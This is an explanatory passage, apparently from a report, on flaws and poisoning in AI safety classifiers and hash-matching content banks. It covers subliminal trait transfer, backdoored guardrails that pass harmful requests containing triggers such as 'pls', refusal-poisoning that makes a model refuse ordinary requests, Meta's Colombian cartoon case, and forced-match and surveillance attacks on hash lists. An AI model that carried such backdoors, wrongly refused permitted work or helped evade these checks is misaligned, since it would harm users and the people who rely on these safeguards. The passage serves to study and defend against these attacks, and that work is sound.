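This process can go wrong without an attack, most simply when the rules for harmless content leave out a subject. Sharma and colleagues found in early tests that they could reduce false positives by checking what a classifier wrongly refused, adding those subjects to the rules and retraining. This only helps with subjects that turn up in the tests. If the developers never test questions about conserving old photographs, for example, the classifier could keep blocking them because of the chemicals involved.

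Languages and dialects are harder to cover. Translation gives the classifier examples in more languages, but a translated question may not sound like one a native speaker would ask. The generator may also write poorly in a dialect that is rare in its pretraining data, for example because word filters removed such text. Sharma and colleagues report separate refusal rates for chemistry but not for languages or dialects, so the size of this problem is unknown.

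The instructions for the prompt classifier require it to flag every attempt to teach the chatbot "a cipher, a new language" or another form of encryption, whatever the content. The rule is meant to stop coded requests, but a linguist explaining the grammar of a little-known language might also trigger it. The classifier must also flag any completely unintelligible conversation, so it could mistake ordinary speech for code if it understands the dialect poorly.

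Sharma and colleagues warn that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or wander off topic, and that training on such text can make the classifier worse. If a refusal enters the training set as an example of a harmful answer, the classifier may learn to treat apologies as a sign of harm. Filtering out refusals prevents this but leaves fewer examples on the subjects the generator refused to write about. If the refusals cluster on one subject, the classifier could miss harmful content about it.

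Labels can also be wrong when the same model writes and labels the examples. If a developer asks for a harmless request and labels whatever comes back as harmless, the label may not match what the model wrote. Sharma and colleagues had this problem when they used a language model to invent new jailbreaks and "benign" requests for comparison. Many of the supposedly benign requests were too close to the forbidden categories. The researchers left this data out of the training set for their chemical weapons classifiers because it added noise, although data from the same method had improved their prototype.

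A second model can check the labels, but this helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trained the successor's first check on labels from another classifier. This check is a simple formula that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The original labels from the generated data worked about equally well, which suggests that relabelling added few errors. But the other classifier had learned from the same kind of generated data, so the comparison can't reveal errors that both sets of labels share. On its own, the formula flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

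Some of a classifier's skew comes from the model it was trained from. Sharma and colleagues trained three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on identical data, and the one without any prior safety or helpfulness training made the best classifier. They suspect that the safety-trained version had already learned a broader idea of harm, such as that all discussion of explosives is dangerous, which conflicted with the narrower rules on chemical weapons. An operator who finds such over-blocking could search the example bank without finding its cause.

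### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In most of these cases, a careful reader could find the faulty examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an effect that a reader would miss. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out everything except numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

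Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher model, trained to write insecure code, had become malicious in other ways too. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the filtered output still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

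The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same or very similar base models. Numbers written by a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the trait to a student based on Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers explain the trait as a small shift in the teacher's parameters. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, learning to imitate the teacher's output tends to shift the student's parameters in the same direction, whatever the output is about. They proved that a single, sufficiently small training step can't move such a student away from the teacher.

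The finding gives guardrail developers a reason to check which model wrote their examples. If a classifier and its generator share a base model, the classifier might pick up a tendency that inspecting the examples would not reveal. *Rapid Poison* used Gemini to write examples for a classifier based on Llama, so the effect should not occur there. Ordinary skew in the content can still pass between unrelated models, because any model can learn a visible pattern.

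The experiments don't show that a guardrail would become biased in this way. The students learned to write like their teachers, whereas a classifier mainly learns to label text, although Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier was also trained to predict the text itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the formula and the classifier that labelled its data both relied on Claude Sonnet 4. But training the formula didn't change that model's parameters, so the proposed mechanism would have little effect.

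### Poison from an outside supplier

Contractors who supply harmless examples can also write to the training data, as can anyone who publishes a training set for others to download. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, consider an attacker who offers a malicious dataset for download or works at a company that fine-tunes models for others, which means training existing models further, usually on a much smaller dataset. The poisoned examples paired harmless requests with a refusal such as "I am sorry I cannot help you with that."

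One study reports that 20 poisoned examples were enough to make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of users' requests. It first appeared in 2024, so the figure may not apply to current models or fine-tuning services. The attack corrupted the model that answers questions rather than a separate guardrail, although a user would see much the same refusal either way.

They also designed a backdoored version, in which the model refuses only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a phrase as ordinary as "follow the instructions", and an operator whose test prompts don't contain it would see nothing wrong.

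A few bad examples can compromise a model even when its training set is large. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

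The poisoning rate can therefore greatly understate the risk of a backdoor. A supplier who contributes 250 entries to a bank of ten million controls only 0.0025% of it, but that might be enough to plant one. This is likely because a rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding more clean data doesn't weaken the backdoor.

Making a guardrail block a common subject should be harder, because the clean data contains harmless examples of that subject. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than misjudging particular requests, and the models were small compared with today's leading ones, so 250 isn't a general estimate of how many entries an attacker needs.

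### Searching a finished guardrail for a backdoor

More recent experiments have put backdoors into guardrail models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, some of which labelled requests "safe" or "unsafe". In the training data for these models, harmful requests had the label "unsafe" unless they contained a trigger, such as "pls", which changed the label to "safe".

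Across the collection, the backdoors also worked on harmful requests that the models hadn't seen in training, and hardly affected performance on ordinary tests. An operator could install a guardrail that passed its usual checks but let through any harmful request containing the trigger word. But in most of the models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, far more than a small supplier could normally contribute.

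Hughes and colleagues then searched for the triggers as a buyer might, with access to the model but not its training data. Their most successful method was to add each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and count how often it caused the unwanted behaviour. Whenever the backdoor worked well, the planted trigger stood out in these counts.

This result is only partly reassuring, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A real buyer could try every token in the vocabulary, but searching for longer triggers quickly becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million possible pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion runs. Some of the triggers in *ToxScreen* also weren't fixed words. In one group of models, the trigger was Generation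 Z slang, which no list of tokens can fully capture.

Methods that searched for the trigger using the model's gradients never found it, and found general jailbreaks instead. But some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which Hughes and colleagues suggest using as a warning sign. It would be a reason to investigate a guardrail, though poor training could also make one easy to jailbreak.

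The tests didn't include a trigger that makes a guardrail block harmless requests. A buyer could adapt the same method to look for one by inserting the names of companies, political parties or medical conditions into harmless prompts and checking whether the guardrail then blocks them.

### Cleaning the training data

An operator who has the training data can search it for poison directly. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this for images, using a small set of examples that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned. The software converts each image into an embedding and compares it with the verified ones. Its estimate that image i is poisoned is

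ŷᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified example j, and yⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.6 to each of ten clean examples. The estimate is about 0.67, so a single close match outweighs ten more distant ones.

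Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. In the attacks that didn't use a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. At most 5% of these attacks then succeeded. Professional inspectors did much worse in an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, missing more than 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels.

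SAGE needs a few poisoned examples that have already been caught, so it is better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to discovering one. Its verified set is also an example bank, with the same weakness as any other. If the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one, similar poisoned images will look clean too.

The attacks in these tests altered images but left their labels correct, while the poisoned samples in *Rapid Poison* were ordinary questions with false labels. Han and colleagues didn't test their method on text. A harmless question about contract law has the same embedding whether its label is "safe" or "unsafe", so a text version of SAGE that ignored labels might remove the poisoned questions along with the correctly labelled ones that could have taught the classifier not to block the subject. To avoid this, an operator would have to compare the labels as well.

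### Whether a backdoor can stay hidden

*ToxScreen* found no method that reliably reveals every backdoor, which leaves open whether an attacker could plant one that defenders could never work out. Digital signatures have this kind of security, because only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid one, and seeing many signatures doesn't help anyone else forge one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't have this property if the attacker plants it only through the labels of training examples.

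The proof treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x sets off the backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains the model on m examples labelled according to V. If the backdoor works, the trained model approximately follows V, so the attacker's training procedure is a way to learn V from m examples. A defender with the same number of representative, labelled examples can run the same procedure. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy has an overall error of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

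If an attacker chose a rule too complicated for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker's own training would also fail. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when the rule was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

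The theorem implies that if an attacker can plant a backdoor with a few labelled examples, a defender needs no more than that to reconstruct it. But the defender first has to know which inputs trigger the backdoor, and finding even one trigger was the hard part in *ToxScreen*. The defender might get those examples from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the model's parameters, or who craft the inputs, as in the image attacks that SAGE looks for. An operator who downloads a finished guardrail therefore has less protection than one who buys labelled examples and trains the classifier in-house. The buyer can also inspect the examples, retrain without one supplier's contribution and compare the results.

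## Meta's image banks and the Colombian police cartoon

An image bank is much easier to correct than a trained classifier because each entry matches copies of one picture or video, and deleting the entry stops the matches. But the matches continue until someone deletes it. In 2022, a cartoon about police violence in Colombia stayed in one of Facebook's banks even though the company's reviewers had sided with users in 210 of 215 appeals.

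The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader recommendations.

### From one picture to every copy

Meta's Media Matching Service banks hold pictures and videos that reviewers have already judged. When a reviewer selects an image, software converts it into a hash and assigns it to a bank for one policy, such as hate speech, or for one section of a policy. The software then looks for posts with matching hashes. Depending on the bank's settings, it may delete a matching post, put a warning screen over it or leave it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search existing posts.

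The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US civil liberties group that commented on the case, thinks Meta probably uses perceptual hashing. If so, a copy with a watermark would still match, but one with text across the picture might not. A bank entry therefore affects far fewer different images than a poisoned training sample can, but it catches nearly every copy of its own image on two of the world's largest social networks.

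The hash contains no information about the caption or who posted it. That hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in almost any context, but footage of an attack can appear in propaganda, a news report or a message of sympathy. After a terrorist attack in Moscow, Meta's specialists decided to remove a video of the attack and added the video to a bank, according to the Oversight Board. Software then removed the same footage from two other users' posts without anyone looking at those posts first. Meta was applying its rules, which banned third-party footage of visible victims at the moment of such an attack.

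### The cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. The text named the police and added "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

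Sixteen months later, in January 2022, software removed the comment because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The comment had three views, and nobody had reported it. The Oversight Board doesn't explain the delay. The most likely reason is that a reviewer added the cartoon to the bank long after the user posted it, and the software then searched old posts.

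Meta rejected the user's appeal, this time citing a different policy, on violence and incitement, but later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Most other users who appealed got their copies of the cartoon back, so they had no reason to go further. The Colombian user's appeal was presumably one of the five that failed, which left the Oversight Board as the next step.

When the Board selected the case, Meta looked at the cartoon again and restored the comment, about a month after removing it. It also reversed every other removal of the cartoon and the resulting penalties on users' accounts.

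### Why the safeguards failed

To prevent this kind of mistake, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter its banks on dangerous organisations. Yet Meta attributed the cartoon's entry to a mistake by one human reviewer. It is unclear whether a second reviewer made the same mistake or the rule didn't apply.

A second opinion helps less if both reviewers find the same images confusing. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 5% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge 0.25% of images, or 250 in 100,000. If they misjudge the same 5%, that number rises to 5,000. The cartoon may well have been a confusing image. A reviewer who didn't recognise the crest or get the joke would have seen uniformed men with weapons, blood and an emblem that could pass for a violent group's badge.

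Meta also had automatic alerts for banked images that went viral or led to many successful appeals. Meta's engineers received the appeals alert for the cartoon around the time the software removed the Colombian user's comment. A month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon or taken it out of the bank. The Oversight Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the staff who could judge the image. Meta didn't say when it would have dealt with the alert.

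In the experiments on SpamBayes and Rapid Response, the main difficulty was noticing a narrow attack. Meta had already detected the problem with the police cartoon, but nobody with authority over its entry in the image bank acted. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in place, so the system kept removing other posts of the cartoon.

The Board also wanted to publish how many copies Meta had removed. Meta spent a long time verifying the number, then barred the Board from disclosing it because, in Meta's view, it didn't reflect the quality of the system. The Board could say only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. Without it, outsiders can't tell what share of the affected users appealed. Meta removed 4,300 copies if 5% of them appealed, and 21,500 if 1% did.

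### Appeals as a signal of bad entries

Meta had 215 appeals, far more than it needed, since a handful can be enough to identify a bad entry. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant 10% of appeals against correct removals and judge each appeal independently. The chance that the first five appeals about a correctly banked image all succeed is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a bank had a million correct entries with five appeals each, flagging every entry whose first five appeals succeed would produce only about ten false alarms.

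The test works only if someone counts the appeals for each entry separately. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). 215 appeals are about 0.003% of that total, too few to noticeably affect any overall success rate.

Successful appeals are also harder to fake than user reports. A group can report an image thousands of times with little effort, but an appeal counts in the image's favour only if a human reviewer upholds it.

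Appeals are less useful when an image is rare. If 40 people post a flyer for a village protest and 5% of them appeal, the bad entry produces two appeals, which could easily be a coincidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended telling users when a bank match had caused a removal and letting them appeal the entry itself. That would help with rare images, because one well-argued complaint could then start a review.

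Automatic rejections can also make a bad entry harder to detect. In a case about a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that software had removed the post and rejected the user's appeal without human review. If an alert system counts such rejections as failed appeals, it will underestimate how often people disagree with an entry.

### Meta's replies to the Board

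The Board made three recommendations. Meta replied to them in detail in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, and lists their status as of June 2026 in *Oversight Board recommendations*.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that have high rates of appeal and of successful appeal | Adopted in part, at a different pace for each bank | Complete |
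| Limit the time between flagging an image for review and removing it from the bank | Adopted in part, with different limits for different banks | In progress |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content under each policy | Rejected | No further updates |

"Complete" is Meta's own label, and it can mean partial adoption. The Board had set a stricter test, which required Meta to show it the appeal rates that trigger a review and to confirm publicly that such reviews covered every bank of violating content. Meta replied that automated alerts covered "most" banks, because no single team ran them all and the auditing systems for newer banks were still being trained.

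Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Reviewers then check the image again and can remove it from the bank. Meta's reply gives no exact thresholds. If the breaker required five successful appeals and a success rate of at least half, the cartoon would probably have triggered it after five or six appeals.

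Some teams were also building a tool to distinguish technical false matches from reviewers' mistakes, because the two need different fixes. If a reviewer banked an image by mistake, deleting it solves the problem, but if the software confused two different pictures, deleting the entry may let the harmful one through.

Meta said teams for some established banks identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours, for possible review. That limit covers only finding the image, not deciding what to do with it. Meta wanted to keep separate limits because some banks respond to sudden events while others prepare for risky periods such as elections. That is a fair reason for different deadlines, but every bank still needs one, and Meta agreed to work towards that.

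Meta refused to publish error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because a later step in its moderation system may correct a bank's mistake. The argument has some merit, since an error in a bank that only sends posts to reviewers does less harm than one in a bank that deletes them. But the Board had asked for figures by policy, not by bank, and in the cartoon case the later step also failed, because Meta rejected the user's appeal. Publishing the error rate alongside the share of errors that Meta later corrected would answer the objection.

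### What has changed since 2023

By February 2025, Meta had committed to implementing, or was assessing whether it could implement, 80% of the Oversight Board's 292 recommendations, according to *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). The report's appendix describes a new system that looks for banked images matching large numbers of harmless posts. The system suspends action on these images until staff have reviewed them, which should happen within 36 hours. Staff remove any image they find harmless from the bank.

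The suspension matters more than the deadline because a slow review would leave users' posts up, whereas in 2022 the cartoon stayed in the bank for as long as nobody dealt with the alert. The suspension could also leave harmful images up. If many people shared a group's banned propaganda picture to condemn it, reviewers might find most of those posts acceptable, and the system could then also suspend removals when the group's supporters post it.

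Taking an image out of a bank doesn't restore the posts already removed for matching it. In the same update, Meta said it was still working on guidance for restoring them. It was also compiling data on the accuracy of its enforcement, but planned to share this with the Board confidentially.

In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, the Oversight Board later asked for similar spike detection for banned symbols such as the kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some pagans use. Meta replied in its own *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that its existing system already covered all its banks on dangerous organisations, including images of symbols. This only partly meets the request, because the same symbol can appear in thousands of different pictures, each with its own hash, and wrongful removals might be spread over many entries without causing a spike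 in any of them. Meta had also told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of two of its three lists of symbols.

None of these updates names another wrongly banked image or gives the number of posts removed by mistake. Because Meta refuses to publish error rates, this is only weak evidence that such errors have become rare. The largest known error dates from the first quarter of 2022, when the Colombian comment was also removed. In its report for that quarter, cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology, Meta said it had restored more than 413,000 posts after a bug in its matching technology. The group also describes this as the wrongful inclusion of more than 400,000 items in the bank, but Meta's figure counts restored posts, and a few faulty entries could account for many of them. Meta blamed a bug for that error and a reviewer for the cartoon, so the two were probably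 separate.

### Banks of permitted images

Meta also banks images that it wants to leave up. When reviewers find that a banked image breaks no rules, staff move it to an "ignore" bank, and the software then ignores copies of it. This prevents other reviewers from repeating the mistake and saves them the time of judging the same image repeatedly.

A wrong entry in an ignore bank would be much harder to discover than the cartoon was. If a reviewer mistook an armed group's recruitment poster for a film advertisement and added it to the ignore bank, every copy would stay up. The people posting it would have no reason to appeal, so the circuit breaker and the spike detection would have nothing to count. Other users might report the poster, but if the software closed reports about ignored images to save reviewers' time, no reviewer would see them.

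Even a correct entry in an ignore bank can lead the system to miss harmful posts if people start using the image differently. For example, someone might post a harmless portrait of a local journalist with a threat. If the bank exempts the whole post instead of just the picture, the threat stays up too.

The circuit breaker also creates a risk because it can lead to an image moving from an enforcement bank to an ignore bank. If reviewers are too lenient on a few appeals and the final review repeats their mistake, Meta's method for correcting over-blocking causes the system to miss images it should block. An attacker could try to bring this about by appealing the removal of borderline images, although staff would still have to approve the move.

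Users have little reason to complain about these errors, so Meta would have to look for them itself. If it checked a random 1% of the posts that match ignored images, it would check about 100 copies of a picture posted 10,000 times. For a picture posted 50 times, there is a 60% chance that it would check none. Reviewing every entry in the ignore bank once a year would cover rarely posted pictures too, and the work would depend on the number of entries, not on how often people post them.

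The Board has given similar advice about "technical corrections", which automatically exempt some accounts from enforcement. It recommended that at least two teams with separate reporting lines approve each exemption, that Meta allow none for severe violations, and that staff regularly search for exemptions created by accident. These precautions would also suit ignore banks. By June 2026, Meta listed the approval rules as complete, but audits of the exempted accounts were still in progress, and it had committed only to assessing whether audits for accidental exemptions were feasible.

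A bank can also miss content without any attack, because nobody added an entry for it. In 2024, the Oversight Board ruled on two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its bank after seeing media reports about it. There were no such reports about the Indian image, and Meta didn't add it until the Board asked. The Board pointed out that many victims aren't public figures and have to find and report every copy themselves.

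### What an error can show about attacks

The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked whether the Colombian government played any part in adding the cartoon to the bank. Meta blamed a reviewer's mistake, and the Board treated the case as an error. The case is still useful evidence about poisoning, because if someone had planted the cartoon deliberately, Meta would have removed the same posts and, with the alert neglected, the cartoon would have stayed in the bank just as long.

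The case provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could get an image into a bank. An outsider would have to bring the image to reviewers' attention and mislead two of them. A dishonest reviewer would need only one colleague to agree, and could choose an image as confusing as the cartoon.

An attacker would probably also choose an image that fewer people were likely to post. The cartoon produced hundreds of appeals and triggered an alert, but a flyer for a village protest might not trigger one. Blocking the flyer for the three days before the protest could be enough, and even a 36-hour review would be too slow if the first successful appeals arrived the day before.

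Outsiders can also influence a bank openly. In *UK drill music* (2022), the Oversight Board examined a video clip of a song by the rapper Chinx (OS). In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review all posts containing the song, warning that it could provoke gang retaliation. Meta decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat, removed the clip and 52 other posts with the song, and banked the clip. Software then removed matching posts another 112 times. The Board found that Meta didn't have enough evidence of a threat.

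The police made their request directly and Meta could have refused, so this wasn't poisoning in the narrow sense. But the police could get Meta's specialists to consider an image and could supply the background for judging it, which is a form of write access that ordinary users lack. According to corrected police figures, the force made 992 requests about music to social media and streaming companies in a year, all concerning drill, a kind of rap popular among young Black people in Britain. The companies removed content in 879 cases. Only 28 of the requests concerned Meta's platforms.

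Users normally couldn't appeal to Meta against these specialists' decisions, so Meta would have lacked the warning signal it had in the cartoon case. One appeal got through by accident, and an ordinary reviewer found the clip harmless and restored it. Meta removed it again eight days later, after a second police request. The disagreement was a good reason to check the entry, but it didn't prove the entry was wrong, because the reviewer hadn't seen the information from the police.

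The Board's ruling came too late to restore Chinx (OS)'s own account. Removing the video had added a strike that took the account over the limit, so Meta disabled it. Six months later, an automated process permanently deleted the account and everything on it.

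## Secret hash lists of illegal and intimate images

Meta's reviewers could look at the police cartoon and see that it was satire. But many platforms also use lists from outside organisations and receive only the hashes. The main lists cover child sexual abuse images, terrorist material and intimate pictures shared without consent. Withholding the pictures protects the people in them, but it also prevents platforms from checking what an entry shows.

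### How a hash matches an image

A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. Software typically computes a perceptual hash by shrinking the picture to a standard size, measuring features such as changes in brightness, and turning the measurements into a string of bits. Meta's PDQ produces 256 bits, Microsoft's PhotoDNA 1,152 and Apple's NeuralHash 96.

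The software flags an image X if

D(P(X), c) ≤ t for at least one entry c on the list,

where P(X) is the image's hash, D is the distance between two hashes and t is the threshold. For PDQ, the distance is the number of bits that differ, or that number as a share of all bits. Suppose a hash had only ten bits and the list had one entry, 1011001110.

| Uploaded image | Hash | Differing bits | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
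|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resized copy | 1011001010 | 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Cropped copy | 1001011010 | 3 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Unrelated holiday photo | 1110001011 | 4 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

The entry covers 56 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit hashes at t = 2 and 386 at t = 4. Real hashes are much longer, so unrelated pictures can differ in more bits, but the operator still has to choose between missing altered copies and flagging innocent images.

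### What a platform receives

Curators such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain collect illegal images, compute their hashes and share them with companies. When a user's upload matches a hash, the company's staff may look at the upload before reporting it, but they can't compare it with the original image.

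Possessing child abuse images is a crime, so a curator can't send out the originals for checking. The hashes are confidential too. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues) reports that curators such as NCMEC often impose secrecy through legal agreements, and that companies must sign another agreement to get PhotoDNA. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since anyone with both the list and the software could keep altering an illegal image until it no longer matched.

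A platform would learn little from studying the hashes themselves. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes, which disproves the claim by PhotoDNA's designer that the hashes can't be reversed. But a rough shape rarely shows whether a picture is illegal. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, had some success reconstructing celebrity portraits from hashes, but the faces were unrecognisable, and they failed with more varied photographs.

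The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared list of hashes of terrorist material. Member companies contribute the hashes, and each member decides what to do about a match. If one company adds a hash by mistake, the others can receive it without the image that would show the error.

A false match can harm a user far more than the deletion of a cartoon does. Prokos and colleagues point out that companies often ban the people they report for child abuse images, even when the police conclude that the match was false.

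### Planting entries that match a place

The most detailed experiment on poisoning such a list concerns client-side scanning, in which a phone compares pictures with the list before encrypting them. If a picture matches, the provider can decrypt it. Apple proposed such a system in 2021 and withdrew it after heavy criticism, but Britain and the European Union have also proposed client-side scanning. *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a government could use this scanning to see inside a place of its choice.

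An attacker might want pictures from a hotel room where a journalist meets sources. The attacker needs around 500 images of the room, which the hotel's online tour might supply, and a way to add entries to the hash list. The attacker also needs access to the pictures that phones flag. This access is hard to get, but a government might obtain it through a court order or an employee inside the company.

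If the government controls the curator, it can insert any hashes it likes. Otherwise it has to submit images, and the curator's staff would reject a photograph of a hotel room. It therefore makes small changes to images that do look illegal until their hashes are close to those of photographs of the room. The staff correctly judge these images illegal and add their hashes. As with the poisoned jailbreaks in *Rapid Poison*, inspecting the submission doesn't reveal its effect.

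One hash can't match every photo of a room, because perceptual hashes change much less when an image is resized than when the camera angle changes. Rotating a picture by five degrees changes more than 10% of its PDQ bits. Hooda and colleagues therefore looked for a limited set of hashes that would match as many likely photographs as possible.

The researchers couldn't experiment with illegal images, so they used the hashes of 500,000 ordinary photographs as the list. They added 1,000 planted hashes, equal to 0.2% of the list. They tested PDQ and SSCD-Hash, a function they built from a neural network that recognises copied images. They used Instagram photographs of four tourist sites, with separate sets for the attacker and the users under surveillance. Two of the researchers also filmed two rooms with different phones, one as the attacker and the other as the user. The table gives the share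 of the users' pictures that the planted hashes matched.

| Place | PDQ | SSCD-Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Stonehenge | 25.8% | 24.7% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| Room 1 | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| Room 2 | 42.4% | 77.3% |
| Average | 23.7% | 36.2% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 30% fits the average for SSCD-Hash but not for PDQ, which Meta uses. The two rooms also raise the averages, because the roughly 10,000 user pictures from each were video frames, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. The tourist sites alone average 20.4% for PDQ and 23.9% for SSCD-Hash, which is still a lot of private photographs for 0.2% of a list.

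Planting more hashes brought diminishing returns. With SSCD-Hash, 500 planted hashes captured about 22% of pictures on average, and 5,000 captured about 42%.

The attack also captured fewer pictures when the furniture had moved or people blocked the view of the room. Moving the furniture lowered the capture rate by 65% with PDQ and 27% with SSCD-Hash. With SSCD-Hash, the attack captured 65% of pictures with nobody in view, 22% when a person filled a quarter of the frame, and none when a person filled more than 35%. A close portrait of a source would probably not be captured, even though the source is the person the government most wants to identify.

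The provider might not notice the attack. On a large collection of ordinary scenes, the planted hashes raised PDQ's false positive rate from 0.218% to an average of 0.267%, or by about 490 pictures per million. However, the rate without an attack was already unrealistically high for a large service. At that rate, a company that scanned a billion pictures a day would get more than two million false matches. It would need a stricter threshold, which would also make the attack less effective.

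Hooda and colleagues measured how many altered images a stricter threshold would miss. They made slight, moderate or heavy changes to the cropping, brightness, contrast and colour of listed images, then counted how many the system still found. The counts are approximate.

| Hash function and threshold | Slightly altered | Moderately altered | Heavily altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ, 0.32 | 80% | 30% | 15% |
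| PDQ, 0.17 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| SSCD-Hash, 0.10 | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| SSCD-Hash, 0.02 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

A designer who did not consider surveillance might choose the higher thresholds, which let the attacker capture more than 40% of the photographs. The lower thresholds protect the rooms from surveillance but make the system miss most altered copies of illegal images. The same threshold applies to planted and genuine entries, so raising it to catch more altered copies also helps the attacker. In most settings, the share of photographs captured rose faster than the share of illegal images found.

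These experiments leave out a safeguard in Apple's design, which prevented the provider from decrypting anything until an account had accumulated a minimum number of matches. Apple's engineers put that minimum at about 30, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. At a capture rate of 20%, someone would have to take about 150 photographs of the place before the government saw any of them.

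Another option is to use only hashes that curators in two countries have both listed. This would stop a government from adding entries just by giving orders to its own curator, but an attacker could still send the same altered images to both curators. An independent auditor with access to the original images would also struggle to catch them, because they would look illegal and the changes would be too small for a person to notice. Platforms could instead require a match under two unrelated hash functions. Forcing both to match should be harder, but the system would miss more altered copies of listed images.

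### Forced matches and accidental matches

Hooda and colleagues' attack relies on forced matches, in which an attacker alters one image until its hash is close to another's. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) distinguishes between altering images before and after a hash enters a database. Altering an illegal image beforehand poisons the list. If an attacker instead alters an innocent picture afterwards to match a listed hash, the list is unchanged, but the picture can incriminate whoever receives it.

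Forced matches have become much easier to produce for PhotoDNA. Deryck and colleagues derived a function that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to make visually different images match exactly, in seconds or minutes on a laptop, and their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time. Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks work on the version now in use, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Researchers also forced matches in Apple's NeuralHash soon after its release in 2021, helped by being able to examine its neural network directly.

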